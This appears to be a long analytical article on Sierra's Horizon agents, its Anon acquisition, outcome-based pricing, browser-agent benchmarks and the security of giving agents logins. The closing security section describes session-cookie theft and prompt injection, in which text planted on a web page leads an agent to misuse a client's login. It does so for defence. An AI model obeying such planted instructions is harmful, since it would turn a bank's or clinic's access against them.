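Sierra designed its first agents to resolve a customer's problem in a single conversation. On 16 July 2026 it launched Horizon for longer jobs. An insurer may take days to answer a request for prior authorization, for example, and a mortgage can take weeks. Mason linked the purchase of Anon to Horizon because longer jobs are more likely to require something the agent can do only through a website.

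### How Horizon works

The main example in Sierra's launch post, *The next Horizon in agents*, is a US healthcare provider that uses Horizon to schedule referrals. When a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist, arranging the appointment can take dozens of texts and phone calls with the patient, the specialist's office and the referring doctor. Sierra did not name the provider or publish any results from it.

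The calls are often about small obstacles. The patient may not pick up, or the specialist may need a document that the family doctor hasn't sent. Bavor said in a November 2026 interview that the two offices may also use different codes for the same type of appointment, so whoever books it has to know how both offices work (Health Data Management, *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings*, 2026).

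An agent that handles one conversation at a time can make any of these calls, but nothing connects them. Horizon adds planning between calls. Suppose the patient says on Monday that she can only come in the morning, and the specialist's office says on Tuesday that it has no free mornings for six weeks. The agent has to decide whether to ask the patient about afternoons, try another specialist or wait for a cancellation. It makes that decision between calls and revises it when new information arrives.

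According to Sierra's *Horizon* product page, the client chooses the goal and the agent plans the steps. The client can also set which events prompt the agent to contact people and when it should leave them alone, for instance because they have opted out or are already dealing with the matter. Rules about when to leave people alone matter more for Horizon than for ordinary customer service because the agent often makes the first contact, and a persistent agent could easily become a nuisance without them.

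### What the Context Engine remembers

Horizon depends on a second product, the Context Engine, which stores information about each customer and uses it to choose the agent's next step. Sierra's *Rent the intelligence, own the relationship* describes two kinds of information. The business already has some of it, such as bills, claims and appointments. The agent collects the rest as it works, such as the fact that a customer ignored three offers and accepted the fourth.

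The Context Engine also records how each decision turned out. It usually picks whatever has worked best for similar customers in similar situations, but in a small share of cases it tries a promising alternative to find out whether it works better. Sierra gave the example of customers with large unspent loyalty balances. These customers kept turning down discounts and leaving, though a manager might take the balance as a sign of loyalty. The agent learned to try to renew their interest in the service before mentioning price.

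Sierra conceded that these trials "may cost a little in the moment". That is reasonable when the agent is testing discounts on a subscription, but a patient who misses an appointment because the agent tried a new style of reminder could lose much more. Small clients will also learn slowly. If the agent tries an alternative in one case out of twenty, a clinic with 300 referrals a year gets 15 trials a year, far too few to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

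The client owns the record and can export it, according to Sierra's *Context Engine*. Taylor made this a selling point on launch day. *Sierra Horizon* (Stone, 2026) quotes him telling CNBC that the accumulated memory of a company's customers would not go to its competitors or to the makers of AI models.

Clients also decide which actions the agent may take alone and which a person must approve. Sierra has not published a standard list, so these will vary. A clinic might let the agent offer any free appointment but require a nurse to approve a change of specialist. A lender would probably want an employee to approve the terms of a loan. Requiring approval makes a bad mistake less likely, but the job then waits until someone reviews it. Horizon logs what prompted each contact and what the agent decided, and the client can check the log afterwards.

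### Where an agent without a browser gets stuck

A loan or a prior authorization involves several organisations. A mortgage lender's agent can probably reach the lender's own loan system through an API, but it may also need proof of income from an employer, a policy document from a home insurer and a record from a county office. If the county office offers only a website, an agent without a browser has to pass that step to an employee, who must read the case, log in, find the record and report back. The step might take five minutes, but the case could wait two days in the employee's queue.

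Mason argued that Anon's technology would let agents do more of these steps themselves. His argument is sound, but where there is no API, an agent that can talk can also phone the other organisation instead of using a browser. Sierra's main example of a Horizon job, the referral, doesn't need a browser, since the product page lists phone and text messages as its channels and the provider's health record system as the only software involved.

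A phone call works only if somebody answers, and even then the agent may wait on hold or the clerk may mistype what she hears. A portal is usually open at night and gives the agent a reference number. A browser therefore lets Horizon handle more kinds of jobs, and some of them faster, but Horizon could already do useful work without one.

Sierra may also have owned some of this technology before it bought Anon. Software from Takeoff, the startup it bought in July, already worked across "voice, SMS, email, portals and APIs", according to CXM's *Sierra Acquires Long-Horizon Agent Startup Takeoff*. Takeoff's team was working on Horizon well before Anon arrived. Anon is therefore more likely to improve logins and error recovery, the problems it had spent three years on, than to add a completely new ability.

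### The Plaid partnership

For bank data, Sierra instead partnered with Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to financial apps. Sierra announced the partnership a month after the Horizon launch, and customers can now connect a bank account without leaving the conversation with the agent.

Sierra gives the example of a borrower whose credit score is slightly too low for a loan. The application would normally stall there. Instead, the agent asks for permission to look at the borrower's account, which the borrower connects through a Plaid window. The agent then receives income and spending data, which may show that the borrower can afford the repayments.

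A browser agent adds little when a supplier like Plaid can already provide the data. The agent could sign in to the bank's website and read the same transactions from the page. But Plaid maintains the connections to banks and delivers the data in a fixed format, so Sierra doesn't have to deal with redesigned pages or misread figures. Customers also give explicit consent at the start of each connection.

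Plaid was able to build its business because millions of people want to share the same few types of data from their banks. No similar company covers every county office, insurer and medical practice that a Horizon agent might have to deal with. Anon's technology could reach at least some of them.

### Why charging by result makes unfinished jobs expensive

Most AI companies charge for usage, often per token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Sierra prefers outcome-based pricing, in which the client pays for a completed result. Its examples include a loan originated, a driver onboarded, an insurance claim paid and a subscriber retained. With Horizon, Sierra pays for the tokens itself.

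Sierra can therefore earn nothing from a job that its agent nearly finishes. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* (December 2024) says that in most cases the company doesn't charge if the agent has to pass the case to a person. Sierra lost little when the case was a five-minute chat. But a Horizon agent might make thirty calls and collect every document for a prior authorization, then hand the case over because it can't use the insurer's portal. Unless the contract allows partial payment, Sierra has paid for that work and can't bill for it.

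Browser use could raise Sierra's profit even if it makes each attempt at a case more expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sierra charges $10 for each completed case, spends $3 on each attempt, and completes 60% of cases. Its average profit is $3 per attempt. If adding browser use raises the cost of an attempt to $4 and the completion rate to 80%, the average profit rises to $4.

| For 1,000 cases | Without a browser | With a browser |
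|---|---|---|
| Completed cases | 600 | 800 |
| Fees at $10 each | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of all attempts | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Left over | $3,000 | $4,000 |

Sierra would earn an extra $1,000 per thousand cases. The client could gain too. If each case the agent hands to an employee costs the client $20, avoiding 200 handovers would save the client $4,000, while its fees would rise by only $2,000.

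In general, browser use pays if the fee multiplied by the rise in the completion rate is greater than the added cost per attempt:

fee × (new completion rate − old completion rate) > added cost per attempt

With a $10 fee and an added cost of $1, the completion rate has to rise by more than 10 percentage points, to above 70%, for browser use to increase profit. At a fee of $500, which might be plausible for a loan, a rise of just over 0.2 points is enough. At a fee of 99 cents, browser use would lose money even if it raised the completion rate from 0% to 100%. This is why browser agents suit Horizon better than ordinary customer service, where the fee for each case is much lower.

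Sierra could do even better by opening a browser only when it needs one. If it spent the extra dollar only on the 400 cases that would otherwise fail, and still completed 80% overall, it would have $4,600 left instead of $4,000.

This calculation leaves out the costs of engineering and mistakes. In the earlier example, making an automation reliable on one website cost $15,000. At a gain of $1,000 per thousand cases, Sierra would need 15,000 cases on that site to recover it. A large insurer's portal could easily supply that many, especially if several of Sierra's clients use it, but a small county office could not. Mistakes could also cancel the gain. If 5% of the 200 extra cases went wrong and each cost Sierra $100 to fix, Sierra would lose the entire $1,000.

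Charging by result also gives Sierra a reason to give up on hard cases. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finishing a case, and trying would cost another $3. At a $10 fee, the expected income is $2, so Sierra would save money by handing the case over at once. Its main reason not to is that the client might leave. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) acknowledges that the company loses both customers and profit when it fails to deliver.

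According to the same post, this kind of pricing requires that the software do the work largely by itself and that both sides can tell it produced the result. Handing the job to an employee partway through violates both conditions. If the agent prepares the authorization request but an employee submits it, Sierra and the client could argue about who completed it. They avoid that argument if the agent submits the request itself. For simpler work, such as routing callers to the right department, Sierra sometimes charges per conversation.

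### Which result should the client pay for?

In the November interview, Bavor said that one of Sierra's agents had doubled the number of mammograms a provider scheduled. In his example, the agent contacted a patient who was overdue for screening, asked when she was free, checked three nearby clinics, and followed up with an appointment and reminders. He said that Sierra charges only if the agent achieves such a result.

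Health Data Management objected that he gave no figure for how many women had the screening. A patient may book and then find that the clinic is too far away, her insurance doesn't cover the scan, or another office hasn't sent the order for it. He also didn't name the provider, so outsiders can't check his account.

The difference could be large. Suppose 1,000 women are overdue for a screening. Without the agent, 100 of them book and 80 attend. With the agent, 200 book, but many agree only because it was persistent, and 100 attend. Bookings double, while screenings rise by a quarter. If the provider pays $10 per booking, it is paying $20 per screening.

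Paying only for completed screenings might solve this, but Sierra would want a higher fee because attendance also depends on things the agent can't control, such as the weather or a sick child. Attendance is also harder to attribute to the agent than a booking, since a woman who attends might have gone anyway. A provider could pay per booking, track attendance separately and lower the fee if attendance fell. Health Data Management suggested following the whole group, from those eligible to those reached, those who booked and those who completed the exam.

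Other results on Sierra's list raise similar questions. If a subscriber accepts a discount but cancels two months later, the agent has hardly saved the subscription. An insurer wants its agent to get only valid claims paid, rather than as many as possible. For a prior authorization, the client could pay when the insurer receives the request or when the insurer approves it. The agent has much more control over whether the request is received, but the patient needs it to be approved.

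Definitions of a resolved case can be generous, even for short conversations. Fin, a rival customer-service agent, costs 99 cents per resolution. According to Stripe, which handles Fin's billing, a case counts as resolved if the customer confirms it or doesn't ask for more help after the last answer, so the count will include some customers who gave up.

Sierra's published customer results cover setup times and single conversations, so they don't show how well its agents handle long jobs. Nicastro reported that Nordstrom's voice agent went live in five weeks, that Cigna's cut the time to verify a patient's identity by 80%, and that the agent for LINEMO, a Japanese mobile service, resolved 97% of inquiries. Dina noted that Guardian, which is also assigning payments and claim-status questions to Sierra's agents, has not published any targets.

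### What rivals offer

Decagon, which also sells customer-service agents, launched browser use three months before Sierra announced the Anon deal. In *Introducing Browser Actions*, Jiang (2026) gave almost the same reason as Mason: many claims systems, partner portals and supplier dashboards offer only a login screen and buttons. She also gave a second reason. Some older systems could have an API connection, but only the client's own IT department can build it, which may take months.

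Jiang's main example is a bank customer who reports a lost or stolen account. The agent asks the customer questions in a chat, fills in the bank's online form, whose pages change with the answers, and submits the report. It logs every step, and if an expected box is missing, it stops and passes the case on. This is easier than a Horizon job on another company's portal because it takes place within one conversation and on the bank's own public pages. Jiang gave no figures for how often the agent succeeds.

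Salesforce has concentrated on long jobs. In September 2026 it introduced a runtime, the software that keeps an agent going, for goals that take weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, wrote that it saves the agent's progress between sessions, resumes the plan after an interruption, and adjusts to the user's feedback. Horizon does much of the same. The first agent to use the runtime was Hunter, a sales agent that Salesforce was piloting and planned to release generally in November. A salesperson could ask Hunter to rescue deals that might fall through before the end of the quarter, and it would make a plan and ask for approval at certain points. Rijo noted that Salesforce hadn't explained how customers would set those points.

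Sierra will not be the only company combining long jobs with browser use. In June 2025 Salesforce completed its purchase of Convergence.ai, a London startup whose agents could work through websites and cope with pop-ups, errors and redesigned pages. Salesforce said it expected the team to play a central role in Agentforce, its product for building agents.

Salesforce also owns Fin, formerly called Intercom, which it agreed to buy in June for about $3.6 billion and acquired in September (Salesforce, 2026). By then Fin had more than 30,000 customer companies, according to Salesforce (2026). Yet Intercom describes only API connections and MCP, a standard way to link AI models to other software, in its account of how Fin takes action. It also reports that Fin resolves an average of 76% of conversations without a person.

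Fin can do a lot without a browser because its typical jobs stay inside the client's own systems. An online shop that wants an agent to issue refunds can connect it to Shopify or Stripe through their APIs. Intercom also charged only 99 cents per resolution, which left little to spend on opening a browser. Sierra needs browser agents more than Intercom does because it wants larger fees for jobs that involve other companies.

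### Buying, building or renting

Anon fits a pattern of Sierra buying small, specialised teams. In late March 2026 Sierra bought Opera Tech in Japan and Receptive AI, which specialised in voice agents. It then bought Fragment, a French startup that automated workflows with AI, according to Customer Service Manager's *Sierra Strengthens AI Agent Roadmap with Fragment Acquisition*. Fragment's two co-founders joined Sierra's engineers. In July Sierra bought Takeoff, whose team of three had built up almost $10 million in yearly revenue since January, according to its founder's post on Sierra's blog.

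Sierra could instead have paid one of several AI model makers for browser use, but customers of these services still have to build part of the system. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, explains that the model only proposes each click or keystroke. The developer has to supply a secure, isolated computer and the code that carries out the action.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running office and IT work, took this route with a model from Anthropic. ServiceNow's *Adaptive desktop actions for web-based tasks* warns customers that the feature relies on a beta version of Anthropic's technology and comes without warranties. The feature also can't upload files from the user's computer, which would be a serious problem for prior authorization, where the agent has to attach the doctor's notes.

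Sierra could also have rented the rest of the system. Deck sells isolated computers for agents, along with software that manages credentials and records each session. Sierra could have adopted such a service quickly, but each bank or hospital would have had to trust one more company with its logins. Sierra would also have paid Deck for failed attempts while earning nothing from them, and it would have depended on Deck to fix the cause, much as Anon once depended on its customers' agents.

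Sierra could have afforded to build its own system, which would have given it full control. But many faults appear only on real websites, so a new team would have needed months of failures to learn what Anon already knew. Some of that knowledge will not carry over, because Anon wrote its early code for consumer sites, but its recent work for banks and healthcare companies is closer to what Horizon needs.

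Buying a small startup like Anon was probably a cheap way for Sierra to save time. Much of the value would be in the people. When Salesforce bought Convergence, it said talent mattered even more than technology in the deal, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce acquisition of Convergence adds Agentforce talent*. Depending on a few people also makes such purchases risky, since a team of three loses a third of its experience when one person leaves.

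Model makers are improving their models' ability to use browsers, which could make part of the purchase obsolete. In February, Anthropic bought Vercept to make its Claude models better at operating software as a person would (Anthropic, 2026). If a rented model can soon read pages and recover from errors by itself, Sierra will need less of Anon's code for those tasks. It will still need a safe way to store a client's credentials and handle one-time codes, because a better model doesn't give Sierra permission to access anyone's account.

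## How reliable are browser agents now?

Mason wrote that the best browser agents "now outperform people on many real-world tasks", but he didn't name the tasks or cite a test. Published benchmarks support his claim for short tasks, but much less so for tasks that take a person an hour or more, which are the ones Sierra most needs browser agents to do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of judging the results. These are the best published scores on five of them, counting only tasks that the agent completed in full:

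| Benchmark | Tasks | Best agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 short tasks on a desktop computer | 90.2% | About 72%, on an earlier version |
| WebArena | 812 tasks on copies of websites | 71.2% (January 2026) | About 78% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on live websites | 97.0% | No figure |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 jobs that take a person a median of 1.6 hours | 41.7% | No figure |
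| HealthAdminBench | 135 healthcare office tasks | 51.9% | No figure |

### Short tasks

OSWorld's tasks involve web apps, office software and files. A script inspects the computer after the agent has finished, so any method that produces the right result counts. Steel, a company that compiles benchmark results, reports that people scored 72.36% on the original tasks and the best early model scored 12.24%. In July 2025 the researchers who run OSWorld fixed faulty tasks and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified.

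Scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October 2025, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The agent with the top score, 90.2%, could also write and run code, an ability that is less useful on another company's website.

These agents have probably overtaken people on OSWorld, though the comparison is rough because people attempted the original tasks and might have scored higher on the repaired ones. The median task takes a person only about two minutes, but office workers do many tasks of that length, so the ability is still useful.

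WebArena tests agents only on websites, using copies of a shop, a forum, a map, a content management site and a collaborative software development site. A program checks the outcome, for example whether the right item is in the shopping cart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the human score at about 78%. The best agent in Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena* had reached 71.2% by January 2026, and newer models may well have passed the human score.

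Some of the remaining failures are scoring errors. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because either the agent had completed the task or the task was impossible. On WebArena, 5 of the 23 verdicts reviewed were wrong. In one case, the benchmark's checker failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations.

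If the same share of the best WebArena agent's failures were checker errors, its true score would be about 77%, close to the human score. But a faulty checker may have lowered the human score too. Dong and colleagues also looked only at failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often a checker passes incorrect work. *Web$hell* describes a revised version, WebArena-Verified, which compares each agent's answer and recorded actions with criteria written for that task.

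Online-Mind2Web is closer to real use because its tasks run on 136 live websites, which can change or block an agent at any time. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reported that the agent from Browser Use, the company he runs, scored 97%. His example tasks include opening the reviews of a beef recipe, finding legal jobs in San Diego County above a certain salary, and finding the cheapest holiday package for a family of three, all of which can be done without an account.

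An early Claude agent scored 29.0% on this benchmark, according to Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* (2026). In a Princeton University project's test, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored 42.33% using an agent called SeeAct (Princeton HAL's *SeeAct*). Progress has been large, even allowing for differences in the software used to run the models.

But the highest scores are hard to tell apart. OSU NLP, the research group that maintains the benchmark, recommends an AI judge that agrees with human judges 85.7% of the time. Its mistakes partly cancel out, so its overall scores differ from the human judges' by an average of 3.8 points. That is about the same as the gap between Browser Use and GPT-5.4, which scored 93.0% according to Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*.

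### Jobs that take hours

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests much longer jobs. In one, the agent has to claim back travel expenses by reading the employer's policy, collecting receipts from an email account and a bank website, and filling in an old-fashioned claims portal. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

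The jobs have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and an agent completes a job only if it passes all of them. In June 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

Newer models do much better. Steel lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, measured 31.43% for Claude Opus 5. The best rate has therefore risen by half or more since June, but agents still fail to complete most of the jobs without a mistake.

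The benchmark has no published success rate for people. Two people completed each job before XLANG Lab accepted it, so the jobs are possible. But the lab also removed jobs that proved infeasible, so it would be unfair to treat the human score as 100%.

Agents may already be faster than people. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with the human median of 1.6 hours. Astra passed 72.6% of the checkpoints. Whether it outperforms a person depends on how long someone takes to find and fix what it got wrong. If the agent attached the wrong receipt to an expense claim, an employee might have to check the whole claim to find the mistake.

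Length itself made the jobs harder. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of jobs that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. The agents failed because they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check, but seldom because of clicking errors. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Dong and colleagues found that poor planning and missed feedback also caused more failures than wrong clicks on the older benchmarks.

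Sierra also has to absorb the cost of failed attempts if it charges by result. The best agent in June cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed job. A later agent from Simular AI completed 28.25% of jobs at $15.70 per attempt, according to Steel, or about $56 per completed job. At that cost, a browser agent could be profitable on a mortgage but not on a routine query.

HealthAdminBench is the closest of the five to Sierra's plans, since 60 of its 135 tasks concern prior authorization. The best agent that Bedi and colleagues tested completed 36.3% of all tasks and 38.3% of the prior authorization ones. Agents often avoided downloading and uploading files. They also rarely went back to the patient's record when a portal required information they hadn't collected.

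Anthropic later reached 51.9% with two newer models, but it used its own version of the benchmark and gave its agents written guides to each portal. Guidance raises scores a lot. According to Steel, simpler agents' scores rose above 90% when researchers gave them step-by-step instructions for the particular task.

This supports the case for buying Anon, whose engineers spent the past year building agents for particular companies. A team that knows an insurer's portal well can write down the steps for the most common requests, but not for requests it didn't expect, and a long job is likely to include some of those.

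### Why small errors add up

A browser agent can get nearly every step right and still fail often. If all steps must succeed, and an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, the chance of finishing is:

chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)^(number of steps)

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes a 50-step job about 60% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% raises the completion rate to about 95%.

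Catching errors helps almost as much as avoiding them. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time, and its harness detects and repairs four out of five errors. The rate of errors that remain falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the agent finishes about 90% of 50-step jobs. The difference grows on longer jobs. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions on each OSWorld 2.0 job:

| Uncorrected errors per step | 50 steps | 318 steps |
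|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 73% |

The formula can be too pessimistic because real errors are not independent. In HealthAdminBench, GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the checks, and a task has 12.6 checks on average. The formula predicts that it would complete about 9% of tasks, but it completed 26.7%. Part of the difference is due to some tasks having few checks. The rest is probably due to errors clustering. An agent that misunderstands a case gets several things wrong in it, which leaves other cases free of errors.

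The formula can also be too optimistic. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record will copy the wrong diagnosis and attach the wrong notes, and it may not notice the mistake. A long history can also make an agent worse at later work. In χ-Bench, where agents do healthcare paperwork through software tools instead of web pages, the best agent completed 28.0% of tasks when it started each one afresh. When Chen and colleagues had agents work through all the tasks in one session, the rate was 3.8%.

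Errors can also affect many customers at once. If an insurer redesigns its portal, every job on that portal may fail the next morning. An agent with 95% success over a year might fail on one case in twenty, spread evenly, or it might work perfectly except for 18 days when it fails completely. A clinic could handle evenly spread failures with a small daily review, but it would need spare staff to cover the 18 days.

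An average also counts every failure equally. An agent that stops and asks for help delays the work by a few minutes, while one that requests the wrong procedure and reports success may delay a patient's treatment. Some harm doesn't appear in a success rate. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files and filled the disk.

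### Sierra's test of consistency

Sierra created τ-bench (tau-bench), one of the best-known tests of whether an agent can do the same job correctly every time, and published it in June 2024. In each task, a second language model plays a customer with a goal, such as switching to an earlier flight. The agent has to talk to the customer, follow a company's rules on things like refunds and fees, and look up or change records.

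The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received all the necessary information. The agent works through APIs, so τ-bench doesn't test browser use, the ability that Anon adds. But its measure of consistency would work equally well for browser agents.

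That measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the following for each task and take the average, using the definition that *CAST* (2026) cites:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in six attempts out of eight, for example, there are 28 ways to choose two attempts and 15 of them contain only successes. Its pass^2 on that task is 15/28, or about 54%.

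If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on all eight attempts, is about 43%. So if eight customers made the same request, the agent would probably fail at least one of them. When Sierra introduced the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Pass^k can also show that an agent is more predictable than its average suggests. The best agent in Chen and colleagues' tests scored 28.0% on one attempt and 18.7% on pass^3. If it had the same 28% chance on every task, its pass^3 would have been about 2%, so it must have done some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. A company could find the tasks it does dependably in advance and give it only those.

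Sierra has since made the benchmark harder. In June 2025 it released τ²-bench, which added a telecoms company whose customers also have tools, so the agent has to guide them through some of the work. In March 2026 τ³-bench added voice calls and 97 banking tasks. In the banking tasks, the agent has to find the company's rules in a large collection of documents instead of receiving them in advance.

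At the March release, Sierra reported that the best models scored about 37% on a single attempt at the banking tasks. The best score is now 51.3%, by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty, because *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that in the original tests, even models given the documents they needed reached only about 40%.

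Princeton HAL lists 24 of the 50 older airline tasks as having problems such as wrong answers in the key or contradictory rules. It retested agents on the other 26, and the most consistent agent got 83.1% right (Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Sierra included corrections from other users in τ³-bench.

The customers are simulated, which is a harder problem to fix. *Lost in Simulation* concluded that they are unreliable stand-ins for people, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found differences in behaviour when real people took the customer's role. A real caller might read out the wrong booking number or change her mind after the agent has cancelled the flight. A high score on τ-bench therefore doesn't guarantee equally good service on the phone.

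### How an agent recovers

Mason wrote that Anon's agents could run for hours and "recover when something broke", but he didn't explain how. Long-running software usually recovers from failures through durable execution, which Kiran Prakash of the consultancy Thoughtworks describes in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026).

The system saves the result of every step that involves the outside world. If the computer crashes after step 30, the program restarts from the beginning but uses the saved results instead of repeating those 30 steps, then continues with step 31. The agent can also shut down while it waits for an answer and resume days later, so it doesn't have to keep a computer running.

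This is harder in a browser because the website may have discarded the half-finished form, even if the system saved the patient's details and recorded that the agent had reached the third page. The agent then has to sign in again and refill the form from the saved details. This takes time but does no harm, as long as the agent hasn't submitted anything.

Many faults are brief, so the simplest remedy is to try again. If a page fails to load 2% of the time and the failures are independent, all three of three attempts will fail about 8 times in a million. If the website is down, every attempt will fail, and the harness should wait longer or request human help.

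A browser agent can safely retry reading a page, but retrying a form submission can create a duplicate, even when the system saves completed steps. If the computer crashes after the agent clicks the submit button but before the system saves the result, the restarted program has no record of the submission and would repeat it, so a customer could pay twice if it was a payment form.

Programs that use an API can often avoid this by attaching a unique number to each request. If the same number arrives again, the server returns the first result instead of repeating the action. A web form made for people usually doesn't offer this option. Instead, the harness can save a note that it is about to submit the form, just before the click. If it restarts and finds the note but no result, it should look for the request in the portal's list of submissions before clicking again. If the portal has no such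 list, a person may have to phone the insurer.

Saved progress can also go out of date. Prakash gives the example of an agent that orders factory parts. It may wait two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for delivery, and the supplier may raise the price in the meantime. In the clinic's case, a doctor might cancel a scan while the agent is waiting to log in. The saved record would still show correctly what the agent had done, but submitting the request would now be a mistake. The agent needs to recheck the important facts just before any step it can't undo.

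Engineers may also change the agent's software while a job is waiting. If the new version has an extra step, the saved results may no longer match the program. Anon's customers would rarely have had this problem in jobs that lasted hours, but Horizon's jobs can last weeks.

### What Anon's record leaves out

Anon's strongest evidence is its record on real websites. Mason reported "hundreds of thousands of complex tasks in production", far more than any benchmark contains. But he gave only the number of tasks completed, so the failure rate could be almost anything. For 300,000 completed tasks, a 99% success rate would mean about 3,000 failed attempts, while a 60% rate would mean 200,000.

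He also didn't define "complex task" or say how often an employee had to step in. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks because a person helps with a third of them may still save money, but it saves much less than one that works alone.

There seems to be no published field study of browser agents at work inside companies, though independent researchers could settle some of these questions with one. Online-Mind2Web comes closest because it uses live sites, but its organisers choose the tasks and nobody depends on the results. HealthAdminBench has realistic tasks but uses imitation websites, which lack the logins and timeouts that Anon specialised in handling.

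The most useful figures would be the number of attempts on each website, the share that finished without help, and the share that looked finished but later turned out wrong. Sierra has to count finished jobs to bill for them, so it should soon have the first two. The third is harder to collect, since a clinic may not discover a wrong request until the insurer rejects it weeks later.

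## What are the security risks of giving an agent a login?

Giving an agent a login to a bank's or hospital's accounts creates three risks. A thief can steal the login and use it without the agent. Someone can plant text that causes the agent to misuse the login. The agent can also make a damaging mistake with no attacker involved. Each risk needs its own defences. Encrypting a password, for example, won't stop an agent from attaching one patient's notes to another patient's request.

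### Why thieves want sessions

Until it expires, a stolen session can be more useful to a thief than a stolen password. A thief with the password to the clinic clerk's account on the insurer's portal would still need a six-digit code to log in. If the thief instead copies the cookie from a session the clerk has already opened, the portal may never require a code, because it checked hers at login and now checks only the cookie.

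A website can still ask for another code before an important change, such as a new bank account number. Checking where a session comes from helps less, because an agent's session often moves to a data centre for legitimate reasons, and blocking every such move would block the agent too. Anon used proxies to hide these moves, and a thief could do the same.

Short expiry times limit the damage from a leaked credential. Anon's *The agent authentication stack* (2026), a guide to API keys and tokens, describes one company that revokes a token with narrow permissions and a 30-minute life, and another that has to replace every key it ever issued. Anyone who holds such a key has access, and the same is true of most session cookies. Anon also notes that in 2024 the code-hosting site GitHub detected over 39 million leaked secrets, such as keys and tokens, on its platform.

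A company that stores sessions for many clients is a more attractive target than any one clinic. If 200 clinics each shared the sessions of ten clerks, a single break-in could expose 2,000 accounts. Anon's browser extension was another possible target. Anon let developers build their own extensions around its code, with the same broad permissions, so each developer also had to protect its extension from tampering.

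### What Anon said about custody

Anon described its handling of logins differently over the years. When it launched in April 2024, it was working towards a design in which it would never control the credentials, according to TechCrunch's *Anon is building an automated authentication layer for the gen AI age* (2024). Unlocking them would require both the user and Anon. A thief who copied Anon's database would get only unreadable data, and a dishonest employee couldn't unlock it without the user.

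This design is hard to combine with an agent that works at night. Either the job waits until the user supplies their half of the key, or the user stores that half in software that supplies it automatically, which gives attackers another place to look for it. The browser also needs a readable cookie while it works, so an attacker who controls the server during a job can copy the cookie even if it is encrypted the rest of the time.

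In late 2024, Anon's documentation described a simpler arrangement in which Anon stored encrypted sessions but no passwords. It didn't mention a second key held by the user. Encryption protects the sessions if someone copies the database, provided the keys are stored elsewhere. It doesn't help if an attacker takes over the part of Anon's system that decrypts the sessions, or a client's program that is allowed to request them. Not storing passwords helps because a leaked session opens one account, while a leaked password may open several if the user has reused it.

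By November 2026, Anon said on its homepage that credentials were "never stored", only "streamed through isolated environments". If nothing remains after a job, an attacker has to break in while the job is running. But in 2025 Anon had listed "secure and persistent logins" among its strengths, and something has to be stored for a login to persist. Both statements could be true if the client stored the login, or if Anon didn't count session cookies as credentials. A bank should find out which, because in the first case it guards the login itself and in the second it relies on Anon to do so.

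The homepage also mentions a SOC 2 Type II audit, completed in July 2025. In this kind of audit, an outside accountant checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period, usually several months. The audit is useful evidence that Anon followed its own rules, such as requiring extra approval before staff got privileged access. But it doesn't prove that nobody could steal a session, and it came too early to cover anything Sierra builds with the technology. The homepage doesn't include the auditor's report, which companies usually share only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

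### How a page can mislead an agent

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, to make it follow someone else's instructions. A clerk who reads a stranger's letter telling her to change a payment address knows the order didn't come from her manager. A language model receives the clinic's instructions and the letter as one stream of text, and can't always tell which parts to obey.

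In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, a guide for developers, Chawla argues that training alone won't fix this. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models don't separate the two as firmly, so he thinks the protection has to come from the design of the whole system.

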